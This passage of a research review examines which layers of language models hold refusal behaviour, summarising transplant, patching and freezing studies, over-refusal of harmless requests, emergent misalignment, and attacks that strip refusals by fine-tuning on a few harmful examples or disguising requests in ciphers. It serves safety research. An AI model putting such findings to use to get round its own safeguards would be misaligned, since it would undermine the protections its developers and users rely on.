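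They used two pairs of models. The first paired RealSafe-R1-7B, which was trained on about 15,000 safety examples, with its 28-layer starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The second paired a fine-tuned model, saferlhf_ultra_sft, with the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. From each of three collections of harmful prompts, they kept 30 that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. For the RealSafe pair, they later built a validation set of 100 such prompts. The table shows how many prompts the hybrid models refused.

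| Weights moved | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | RealSafe: SGXSTest | RealSafe: AdvBench | RealSafe: validation (of 100) | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All feed-forward | 19 | 17 | 27 | 61 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
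| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. Part of that advantage may come from their number, since feed-forward networks have about four times as many weights as attention in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. The ratio on the validation set, 61 to 8, is slightly higher than the Qwen model's ratio of weights.

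The two pairs disagree about depth. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 30 of 90 refusals and the second half only 2. In the RealSafe pair the second half tied or won on every set, and on the 100 validation prompts it won clearly, by 44 to 24. The Llama result is hard to square with the idea that refusal is learned in the upper layers, and the RealSafe result is at least partly in its favour. (The pairs may also differ in what the moved weights had learned. Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as trained from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, so if its partner was the plain pretrained model, the moved weights also carried general chat training.)

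Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. They started from the model without safety training and added whichever block restored the most refusals, then the next best, and so on. They ran this search six times, once for each combination of model pair and prompt collection, and layers 8 to 11 were added first every time.

The margins were small. In the RealSafe pair, layers 8 to 11 beat the next-best block by 7 refusals to 6 on TwinPrompt and by 10 to 9 on AdvBench, and tied with four other blocks on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, no single block restored more than 2 of 30 refusals. None restored any on SGXSTest, so the order depended on the tie-breaking rule, which counted other safe answers. On the validation set, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11.

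Chance could easily account for gaps of this size, because the models generated their responses partly at random. Zong and colleagues measured how often the RealSafe hybrids refused 30 harmless prompts, moving the blocks in three different orders. Once all seven blocks had been moved, the hybrid was the same in every run, yet it refused 3 prompts in two of the runs and 6 in the other. The agreement among the six searches is therefore stronger evidence than any single gap, although all six use only two pairs of models.

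The effect of moving a block also depends heavily on which other blocks are moved. On TwinPrompt, moving the eight blocks of the Llama pair one at a time restored 3 refusals in total, while moving them all together restored 21. Layers 20 to 23 restored none on their own, but adding them to the other seven blocks raised the count from 12 to 21. On SGXSTest, adding the same layers to six other blocks lowered the count from 8 to 4.

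Refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches. The RealSafe hybrid refused 24 TwinPrompt prompts with six blocks and 19 with all seven. On the validation set, its refusals fell from 64 to 61, a drop small enough to be chance. But adding the last block also raised wrong refusals on 100 harmless validation prompts from 23 to 33.

Layers 8 to 11, which Zong and colleagues call mid-network, are in the lower half of both models, so freezing the bottom half would keep them fixed.

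### Scaling and retraining particular layers

Two other studies point to layers somewhat higher up. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, made the weights of one layer at a time 10% or 20% larger or smaller and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The most sensitive layer was the one where

[refusals with weights scaled up − refusals with weights scaled down] ÷ size of the scaling

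was largest. This was layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. However, they scaled only layers 11 and above, on the grounds that earlier layers lack safety awareness, so most of the block that Zong and colleagues singled out was never in the running.

To check the choice of layer 13 in another way, they used each layer's hidden states in turn to pick the 1,000 ordinary training examples that looked most likely to weaken safety, then fine-tuned Llama 3 on each set. The examples picked with layer 13 did the most damage. After training on them, the model gave harmful answers to 35.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test, compared with 15% after training on random examples. This supports layer 13 as a good place to read safety-related information, but doesn't show that safety training has to change that layer.

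Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tried to stop Llama-2-7B-Chat from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous by training only some of its layers. At each layer, they measured how much more similar prompts of the same kind (harmful or harmless) were to one another than to prompts of the other kind. They selected the layers where this gap grew fastest, which were layers 12 to 22 counting from 1 (11 to 21 counting from 0). They then trained LoRA matrices on this block and compared the results with training the layers below it, the layers above it, or all layers.

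The table gives the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding requests the model answered, averaged over five test sets, and the model's safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Layers trained | Harmless requests answered | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 96 |
| 0–10 | 81.3 | 96 |
| 11–21 | 90.9 | 96 |
| 22–31 | 76.6 | 97 |
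| All | 90.9 | 97 |

Training the middle block worked as well as training the whole model, and training the upper layers worked worst on all five test sets. This is the most direct evidence here against confining training to the top, because it comes from training each set of layers. But the model could already refuse, and training only refined its ability to identify which requests to refuse, which depends more on recognising harm than on learning to decline.

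Chen and colleagues suggest a reason the upper layers did poorly. In their plots, harmful requests and wrongly refused harmless ones formed separate groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so the groups might still be separate in dimensions the plots leave out.

### Why the methods disagree

The studies use different models, but they would probably disagree even on the same one, because their methods answer different questions.

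| Method | What a positive result shows | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The information is readable | The first few layers onwards |
| Size of change | How far hidden states or weights move | The last layers |
| Activation patching or steering | A change here is sufficient to cause refusal | Layers 5–15 of 32; up to about layer 11 of 19 |
| Removing or scaling | The finished model's refusals depend on something here | Layer 13 of 32; layer 18 of 28; layers 20 and 31 of 42 |
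| Moving weights | Training stored something useful here | Layers 8–11 of 28 or 32, with help from other blocks |
| Training selected layers | These layers can learn the behaviour | Layers 11–21 of 32, for reducing wrong refusals |

A probe may find information that the model never uses. For instance, probes could detect harm in layers where Khindkar and Povarova's removal test had almost no effect.

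Patching can also mislead by producing a refusal without locating the decision. Copying a low layer's hidden state at the word "bomb" changes the request, and copying a high layer's state at the last token transfers the finished answer. Removing a direction shows that later computation depends on it, but an earlier layer may have produced it. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found the strongest dependence in a band from the middle to the upper layers, and noted that this limitation applies to its result.

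Patching between two versions of a model comes closer to showing what training added. *Alignment is localized* copied hidden states from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into the base version. Copying at the middle layers shifted the base model most clearly towards answers that people preferred. The 80 pairs of answers in the test covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusal. A copied hidden state also reflects the computation in every layer below it, unlike a weight transplant, which moves only the chosen layers.

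The size of the difference between the hidden states of refused and answered requests is the weakest guide to where a model decides to refuse. In Sarvam-30B, this difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Steering worked best at layer 8, where the difference was still small, whereas size alone would place the decision in the last layer. The large late difference was also almost perpendicular to the harm direction. It probably reflects the model preparing quite different words, which requires a large change in the hidden state even if a small signal several layers earlier had already determined whether the model would refuse.

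"Late-layer" is therefore a better description of how models finish wording a refusal than of how they decide to refuse. Most tests that intervene on the decision point to a region between roughly a quarter and two-thirds of the way up the network. In RealSafe, however, the upper half accounted for more of the refusals than the lower half, and the last layer of Sarvam-30B could still change the outcome.

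In a 32-layer model, freezing layers 0 to 15 would leave information about harm available to the layers above, but would prevent about half of that middle region from changing during fine-tuning. The model might still learn to refuse, because the upper layers might learn to perform the same function if only they could change.

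## Whether safety behaviour can be taught with the lower layers frozen

When a developer freezes the lower layers, the upper layers have to learn refusal from hidden states that training can't change. If two requests produced the same hidden states after the last frozen layer, no amount of training could make the model treat them differently. Different requests almost never produce exactly the same hidden states, so in practice, teaching refusal depends on whether the upper layers can learn to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones with a limited number of training examples.

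### A small example of a frozen boundary

Suppose the hidden state after the last frozen layer held only two numbers. The first, a, measures how harmful the request looks. The second, b, is 0 for plain English and 4 for text in a cipher. For each kind of request, a varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are 4 for plain harmful requests, 0 for plain harmless ones, 1 for harmful requests in cipher and 0.5 for harmless ones in cipher. So the frozen layers separate harmful from harmless requests well in plain English but barely in cipher.

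Suppose the upper layers refuse a request exactly when a + wb > 2, where training chooses w. The table gives the percentage of each kind of request that the model refuses.

| w | Plain harmful | Plain harmless | Harmful in cipher | Harmless in cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.3125 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 59.9 | 40.1 |
| 0.75 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.7 | 93.3 |

If every training request is in plain English, b is always 0 and w receives no gradient. So w stays at its starting value of 0, and the model answers about five in six of the harmful requests written in cipher.

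Adding requests in cipher to the training data lets w grow, but the model learns to refuse ciphers in general. When w is 0.75, it refuses nearly all the harmful cipher requests and 93% of the harmless ones. Errors are lowest when w is 0.3125, but the model still gets 40% of the harmful requests and 40% of the harmless ones wrong. If the lower layers could train, they might learn to decode the cipher and raise a for harmful requests to about 4, where the original rule would work.

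Real upper layers can compute more than a single weighted sum. Suppose harmful requests had a high value of either a or b but not both, while harmless ones had high values of both or neither. No weighted sum with a cut-off could separate them, but a small feed-forward network could. A linear probe that fails on a frozen layer's hidden states therefore doesn't prove that the layers above it would fail too. Nonlinearity wouldn't help in the cipher example, because the two kinds of coded request overlap in a and have the same b. But real hidden states contain thousands of numbers per token, so the upper layers have far more information to use than just a and b.

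A model that reasons in writing can also avoid the problem by decoding the cipher in its reasoning, so that the frozen layers process plain English.

Overlap at the boundary can also cause wrongful refusals during training. In the example, each request changes the rule in proportion to its a and b, so training on one request also affects the model's response to others with similar values. Chen and colleagues measured a related effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took harmless requests that sound risky and computed two gradients for each, one for the correct helpful answer and one for a refusal. Gradients from truly harmful requests were more similar to the refusal gradients than to the helpful-answer gradients.

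This means that learning to refuse harmful requests also pushes the model towards refusing the harmless ones. Let m be log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer) for a harmless request, ḡ the average gradient from harmful requests, and η a small learning rate. One step on the harmful requests changes m by about

η⟨g(refusal) − g(helpful), ḡ⟩,

where the brackets denote a dot product. The change is positive whenever ḡ has a larger dot product with the refusal gradient. Chen and colleagues didn't compare different frozen prefixes, but a prefix that leaves the two kinds of request close together would probably make this harder to correct.

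### Preference training at the top and bottom of Llama

The clearest test of training only the top layers comes from general preference training. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to hold conversations, then used DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of ranked answers. In separate runs, they trained only the top layer, the top three layers, the bottom layer or the bottom three layers.

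AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give the percentage of answers that an AI judge preferred to a reference model's. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10. Its scores for the partial runs appear to cover only the first turn of each conversation, so the table gives first-turn scores for every run.

| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.99 |
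| Top 1 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 5.67 |
| Top 3 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 6.32 |
| Bottom 1 | 13.9 | 24.8 | 7.37 |
| Bottom 3 | 15.5 | 25.3 | 7.40 |
| All 32 | 15.0 | 26.2 | 7.66 |

On Arena-Hard, training the bottom layer alone gave 94% of the improvement from training every layer. Training the top three layers, with the 29 below them frozen, gave 30%. The general-features view predicts the opposite.

Part of the gap may come from the learning rate. All four partial runs used 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the full run used the best of several settings. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 31.0% to 45.5% when all layers were trained, but reduced it from 41.5% to 11.3% with rank-8 LoRA.

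The best learning rate depends on how many layers are trained, but that can't explain the difference between top and bottom runs that trained the same number of layers. Layers at different depths could still need different rates. Training the top layers lowered the MT-Bench score below its starting point, which suggests that those runs damaged the model, possibly because the rate was too high for those layers. The 16.6-point gap between training one top layer and one bottom layer is large enough that I expect tuning the rate to shrink it rather than reverse it.

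Zhu and colleagues also froze all the original layers and trained one new layer placed beneath them. The new layer began as a copy of the bottom layer with its output matrices set to zero, so at first it added nothing. After training, Llama-3.1-8B won 24.4% of Arena-Hard comparisons, against 26.2% with full DPO, and Qwen2.5-7B won 45.1% against 45.5%. Freezing every original layer therefore cost very little as long as the hidden states entering them could change. (There was a side effect in Qwen, whose second-turn MT-Bench score fell to 6.70, compared with 7.80 after full DPO. Zhu and colleagues blame the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations.)

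These tests measure which answers a judge prefers, mostly for ordinary requests, and none of them measures refusal. A preferred answer may differ from a rejected one in structure, detail and tone throughout, whereas a refusal can follow from a single distinction. Training only the top layers might therefore work better for refusal, provided the lower layers already represent that distinction.

### A different pattern in Qwen

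The advantage of the bottom layers over the top ones doesn't hold for every model. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Zhang and Dong (2025) applied DPO to separate blocks of layers. In the first version, from October 2025, they reported that training the upper third worked best for grammar, logic and factual accuracy. In the 2026 revision, they found a fault in how earlier runs had tokenized text, excluded those runs from the main results, and reached a different conclusion.

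In the revised experiments, they added LoRA to the attention matrices in a window of 9 or 11 neighbouring layers and trained on 10,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and measured the DPO loss on 300 held-out prompts. This loss starts at log 2, about 0.693, because r = 0 for every answer before training. The table converts their results to shares of the loss reduction from training all layers.

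| Position of the window | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Share | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0–10 | 60% | 0–8 | 7% |
| Middle third | 11–21 | 79% | 10–18 | 85% |
| Best window | 6–16 | 97% | 13–21 | 94% |
| Upper middle | 17–27 | 28% | 16–24 | 64% |
| Top | 21–31 | 30% | 19–27 | 41% |

For Llama, the bottom window did twice as well as the top one, which matches Zhu and colleagues' result on the same model, but for Qwen the top did much better than the bottom. Similarly, when Zong and colleagues moved safety-trained weights into other models, the upper half restored almost no refusals in their Llama pair but a good number in their Qwen-based pair. Freezing the bottom half may therefore hinder safety training more in Llama models than in Qwen models, though the evidence comes from only a few models in each family.

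The bottom of Qwen can evidently learn preferences under other conditions, because Zhu and colleagues successfully trained a single new layer there. That layer had 222 million trainable parameters, including a feed-forward network, while Zhang and Dong trained only small matrices in the attention modules. Zhang and Dong's training was also light. Even when they trained all layers, the models ranked the preferred answer first in only about 60% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

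A lower loss didn't reliably mean better answers. Two AI judges preferred a Llama model with all layers trained to one with only layers 9 to 19 trained, by net margins of 6 and 8 percentage points, although the difference in loss could have been due to chance. In a blinded comparison, human raters leaned the same way, but too weakly to be conclusive.

Zhang and Dong then took the Llama model with LoRA in every layer and switched off the trained matrices in one third of the layers at a time. Switching off the lower third cut the overall quality rating by 0.45 on a five-point scale, while switching off the middle or upper third made no clear difference. So the matrices trained in the lower layers contributed more to Llama's answers than the loss suggests, and freezing those layers would have removed that contribution unless other layers made up for it.

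### Learned masks

A mask offers a less rigid way to choose layers than a cut-off by depth. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned models on instructions and then learned which of the changes mattered. For each weight matrix i, they replaced the fine-tuned weights with

original weights + σ(sᵢ) × change,

where σ(sᵢ) lies between 0 and 1. Holding the changes fixed, they adjusted the scores sᵢ to reduce the loss, and treated matrices with low scores as unimportant. Their "layers" are single matrices, of which Llama 2-7B has 225, so one transformer layer can contain both important and unimportant ones.

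The top 75% of matrices had an overlap of about 0.9 across three instruction datasets, measured as the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random choices of 75% would already give 0.6, so the agreement is real but less striking than 0.9 might seem. Between Llama and Mistral models the overlap was only 0.70, which again suggests that the best layers to train differ between model families.

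Shi and colleagues froze the least important quarter of the matrices in Llama 2-7B and got an MT-Bench score of 4.15, compared with 3.98 when they trained all the matrices with LoRA. Freezing the same number nearest the input gave 3.71, and freezing the same number nearest the output gave 3.99. This is another sign that freezing the lower layers hurts Llama's performance more than freezing the upper layers does. But the differences are small, and they elsewhere report 4.33 for what seems to be the same setup that scored 4.15. They tested conversation and knowledge, but not safety.

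### Teaching refusal in part of the network

The closest direct test of refusal supports freezing more strongly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models on harmful requests paired with refusals. They wanted to make the models safer without the loss of ability in mathematics, science and coding that safety training often causes.

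Full fine-tuning changed most layers in many directions at once. The weight changes had a stable rank (the sum of their squared singular values divided by the largest one squared) of roughly 40 to 100. Yet rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe and preserved more of their reasoning ability. Ordinary safety training can therefore change far more of a model than refusal requires, which fits the view that a small change is enough.

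They then restricted rank-1 LoRA to 16 of the 48 layers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using only one matrix in each feed-forward network. They tried layers 5–20, 17–32 and 25–40, saving the model after each of ten passes over the data and comparing the best combinations of safety and reasoning. On mathematics and science, the middle range did as well as training every layer, and on coding it did slightly worse. The early and late ranges did noticeably worse.

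Training layers 17–32 leaves roughly the bottom third frozen, so a developer can teach this model to refuse without changing those layers. Training layers 25–40 left about the bottom half frozen and gave a worse balance between safety and reasoning, but this could be due to a loss of reasoning ability rather than a failure to learn refusal.

This result has two limitations. The model had probably kept some tendency to refuse from earlier training, so the new data may have strengthened an existing response. The 310 safety questions also asked for harmful help without disguise, which corresponds to the first column of the table in the cipher example. Xue and Mirzasoleiman considered jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) out of scope, and their main results don't cover wrongful refusals.

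Adjusting refusal in a model that already refuses seems to require changing even less of the model. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, reduced wrongful refusals in chat models by fine-tuning a single layer, while largely preserving refusals of harmful requests. They trained the layer to move the hidden states of harmless requests away from the refusal direction and those of harmful requests further along it. The size of each move depended on how far the hidden state already lay along that direction. Moving them all by the same amount made the model incoherent.

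In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they used layer 13, where risky-sounding but harmless requests lay between the harmful and ordinary ones. They also report that a flat boundary could perfectly separate the requests a model refused from those it answered. But that boundary reflects what the model already does. To teach refusal from scratch, a developer would need the hidden states to separate requests the model should refuse from those it should answer, and this result doesn't show that they do.

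### Changing a model's general disposition

Safety training might also work by changing how a model behaves in general, without separate examples for every kind of request. Harmful training can apparently have such a general effect. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025, when they found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. If good behaviour spread the same way, plain examples of refusal might also improve responses to disguised requests.

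Emergent misalignment is less consistent than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced it but found that it depended strongly on superficial features of the data. When they controlled for answer length, the reported quick recovery of misaligned models after a little good training mostly disappeared. This weakens the case that the effects of a few good examples would spread as widely as those of bad ones.

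*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that prevents emergent misalignment by restricting a chosen set of features at layer 20. It worked for one pass over the data, but misalignment returned with longer training. One possible explanation was that the layers above had learned to work around the restriction. To test this, the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only layer 20 and those below it. Misalignment still returned, so its return didn't require changes to the upper layers.

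In a further test, patching the hidden state at layer 20 for every generated token removed the misalignment without making the model incoherent or more likely to refuse. A broad change in behaviour can therefore arise below layer 20 and pass through that layer to the output. This is evidence that a developer could freeze the top third of the layers and still change a model's disposition. The researchers didn't try training only layers 21 to 32, so their result doesn't show whether the upper layers could produce such a change on their own.

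### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model to refuse harmful requests with its lower layers frozen, then measured both how it responds to disguised harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The experiment would take fairly little compute with current open models.

A researcher would start with a base model fine-tuned to follow instructions on data without refusals, so that safety training doesn't just revive refusals the model had already learned. One set of runs would freeze the bottom 0, 8, 16 or 24 layers of a 32-layer model. A second set would train blocks of eight layers at different depths, to separate the effect of position from the effect of training fewer layers. Each configuration would need its own learning-rate search and several random seeds. The study should include at least one Llama and one Qwen model, because the two have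 behaved so differently.

The training data would matter as much as the choice of layers. One training set would contain only plain harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Another would add requests in some ciphers and less common languages, with other ciphers and languages reserved for testing. Each harmful test request in a cipher or less common language would need a harmless counterpart in the same one, because a model could refuse all such requests and still score perfectly on the harmful ones. Zong and colleagues' benchmarks supply some of the plain requests, since TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair harmful requests with harmless ones and OR-Bench collects harmless requests that models often refuse.

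The researcher would also check that each model can understand the disguised requests, since a model that can't read a cipher may seem safe only because it can't comply. The test sets would have to be large, because detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% failure rate 80% of the time takes about 2,300 requests per model.

Suppose the model with 16 frozen layers matched the fully trained model on openly harmful requests but refused fewer disguised ones, with both models wrongly refusing harmless requests at the same rate. If adding disguised examples to the training data closed the gap, the frozen layers had already been passing up the necessary information, and the upper layers had not learned to use it from the original data. If the gap remained, the researcher could train a small nonlinear classifier to detect disguised harmful requests from the hidden states at the last frozen layer.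 Success would suggest that the upper layers needed better training, while failure would make it more likely that the frozen layers had to change.

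## Whether freezing layers protects safety behaviour from later fine-tuning

Safety training can involve more than 100,000 examples, yet fine-tuning on between ten and a hundred harmful ones can undo most of it. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals too. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore needs a way to preserve refusals. Freezing layers is appealing because the company runs the training and can enforce the freeze.

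Two studies from 2025 found that freezing a modest number of layers preserved most refusals. A third, from October 2026, tested the same approach on six models using openly harmful data, and the models stopped refusing despite the frozen layers.

### Freezing a band of middle layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a small set of consecutive layers in the middle of a chat model is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones.

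They first compared hidden states. They gave each model pairs of requests, either two normal ones or one normal and one malicious, and measured the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the last token after every layer. A clear gap between the two kinds of pair appeared in the middle layers. The pretrained versions of the models didn't show this pattern, so Li, Yao and colleagues concluded that safety training creates the safety layers. (They could not check this for Phi-3, whose pretrained version Microsoft never released.)

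That conclusion holds for cosine similarity but not for the information in the activations, since earlier experiments showed that linear probes can separate harmful from harmless requests in base models. Cosine similarity combines thousands of dimensions into one number, so a distinction that lies along a single direction may barely affect it.

In the second step, they multiplied the weights of a run of layers by a constant slightly above 1 and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that contain a dangerous-sounding word, such as "kill" in "How do I kill a computer process?" Strengthening layers that contribute to safety should produce more of these wrongful refusals. Extending the run to a layer with no such role weakens the effect, so the count stops rising. They moved the ends of the run one layer at a time until they had an upper and a lower bound. Baek lists the results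 in seminar slides on the paper.

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6–14 | 28% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 32 | 11–15 | 16% |

The two Llama bands include layers 8 to 11, the block that came first in Zong and colleagues' weight transplants.

Their defence, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes the safety layers during later training and updates only the others. Models trained this way gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models and performed about as well on the new task. The training data included ordinary instructions, "implicit" attack data, and backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Baek lists a fourth kind, openly harmful data. Later critics of the SPPFT paper say its evaluation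 covered only backdoor and ordinary instruction data.

Baek notes that the study covered few models, used a private dataset of 721 items, and didn't test strong jailbreaks. SPPFT also has a structural weakness, because it freezes a band of middle layers rather than all the layers up to a given depth. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning can still change layers 13 to 31, as well as layers 0 to 5, which produce the hidden states that reach the frozen band.

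### Freezing the bottom six layers

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, froze the lowest layers instead. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten "identity-shifting" examples, which recast the model as an assistant that obeys absolutely. They measured how often it complied with AdvBench, a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests.

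| Layers frozen (with the token embeddings) | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Bottom 3 | 79.6% |
| Bottom 6 | 1.2% |

Freezing less than a fifth of the layers prevented nearly all the damage. Zheng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a model's knowledge from what they call task alignment, its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. They argue that the ten examples disrupt task alignment but leave the knowledge almost intact. They call this spurious forgetting because the model seems to have lost knowledge that it still has.

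Their evidence on safety is that the damage is easy to reverse. After the identity-shifting examples had reduced the refusal rate from 100% to zero, training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals raised it to about 99%. This suggests that much of the earlier training survived, since ten examples seem unlikely to replace everything it had taught. It doesn't show how much survived, because a handful of examples can also teach some refusal from scratch, as with Zhou and colleagues' LIMA model.

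A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion for facts. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about those people. When they then trained it on 20,000 unfamiliar people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

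They then retrained the damaged model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when retrained right after those 150 steps, and 96% when retrained after it had finished training on the new people. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts.

Changes in the bottom layers seemed to drive the loss. Shifts in the hidden states began there and spread upwards. Zheng and colleagues also offer a simplified theory, in which each of L layers adds a linear function of its input to the running sum. If every layer's weight matrix has size at most δ and training changes it by at most ε, the final hidden states can move by no more than

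L × ε × (1 + δ)^(L−1) × size of the input.

Freezing the bottom k layers replaces the first L with L − k. In a 32-layer model, freezing three layers lowers the limit by 9%, and freezing six lowers it by 19%. A change that gradual can't by itself explain why compliance fell from 80% with three frozen layers to 1% with six. Refusal may depend on a threshold that the model crosses in only one of these cases, but the theory doesn't predict where it lies.

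Freezing also fell well short of preventing forgetting. On the invented people, the best frozen model kept 44% accuracy on the original questions, compared with 11% without freezing. Mixing a fifth of the old data into the new training data left accuracy at 77%. The equivalent for safety would be to add examples of refusals to a customer's dataset.

Freezing layers can make it harder for a model to learn new material. The table gives average scores after the final task for three other kinds of repeated training.

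| New training | No layers frozen | Bottom 3 frozen | Bottom 6 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight instruction tasks in turn | 47.4 | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Editing facts: original wording | 62.5 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Editing facts: reworded questions | 58.2 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Learning new concepts: recall | 36.0 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| Learning new concepts: generalisation | 12.6 | 8.3 | 7.2 |

Freezing helped with the instruction tasks, which resembled what the model had already learned to do, but hurt when the model had to take in new facts. For editing facts, the best result in the original wording (70.9) came from freezing a single layer, and only after the first round of edits. The six-layer freeze that preserved refusals might therefore make a model noticeably worse at learning a company's product catalogue.

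Zheng and colleagues say they don't offer freezing as a defence against jailbreak attacks. They included the safety experiment to show that spurious forgetting also affects safety behaviour. Their result covers ten examples of one unusual kind, on one model.

### A test with openly harmful examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested freezing as a defence in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. (This group is separate from the Lee and colleagues who froze BERT's layers and from those who studied surgical fine-tuning.) They trained each of six chat models, from four families, on 5 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, with three runs for each amount. In their freezing experiments, the defender is a provider who controls the training run and can decide which parameters may change.

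After fine-tuning had damaged the models' safety behaviour, a linear probe fitted to each original model could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, was between 0.75 and 0.995 after fine-tuning on 100 examples. But the scores for both groups had shifted in the same direction, so the probe's old cut-off often no longer separated them. Probes fitted to three base models did nearly as well as those fitted to their safety-trained versions, so most of the remaining ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests comes from pretraining.

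They then looked for the depth at which they could restore refusal. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text and, at a chosen layer, replaced the damaged model's hidden states with the original's for every token of the request and reply. The layers above kept their damaged weights.

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the hidden states at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests. Replacing them at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91%, and at layer 18 on 90 to 93%, close to the original model's rate. Hidden states from a harmless request had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the lowest tested layer at which refusal reaches half of its maximum.

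This seems to be a good argument for freezing, because the damaged upper layers can still refuse when they receive the right hidden states, and freezing every layer up to the transition would guarantee those states. So Lee and colleagues froze each model up to about that depth and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. The ranges cover three runs.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training (%) | Refusal after, no freeze (%) | Refusal after, with freeze (%) | Transition depth without and with freeze |
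|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96 | 0 | 0–1 | 15, then 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100 | 1–6 | 0–3 | 15, then 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 15–18, then 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 19, then 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99 | 0–1 | 0 | 31, then 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93 | 0 | 0–1 | 36–40, then 43 |

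Freezing the lower layers preserved essentially no refusals in any of the six models. The freeze covered the whole of the original site in four of them. It may not have done so in OLMo-2-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, because some of their transitions lay just above the frozen region when they were trained without the freeze.

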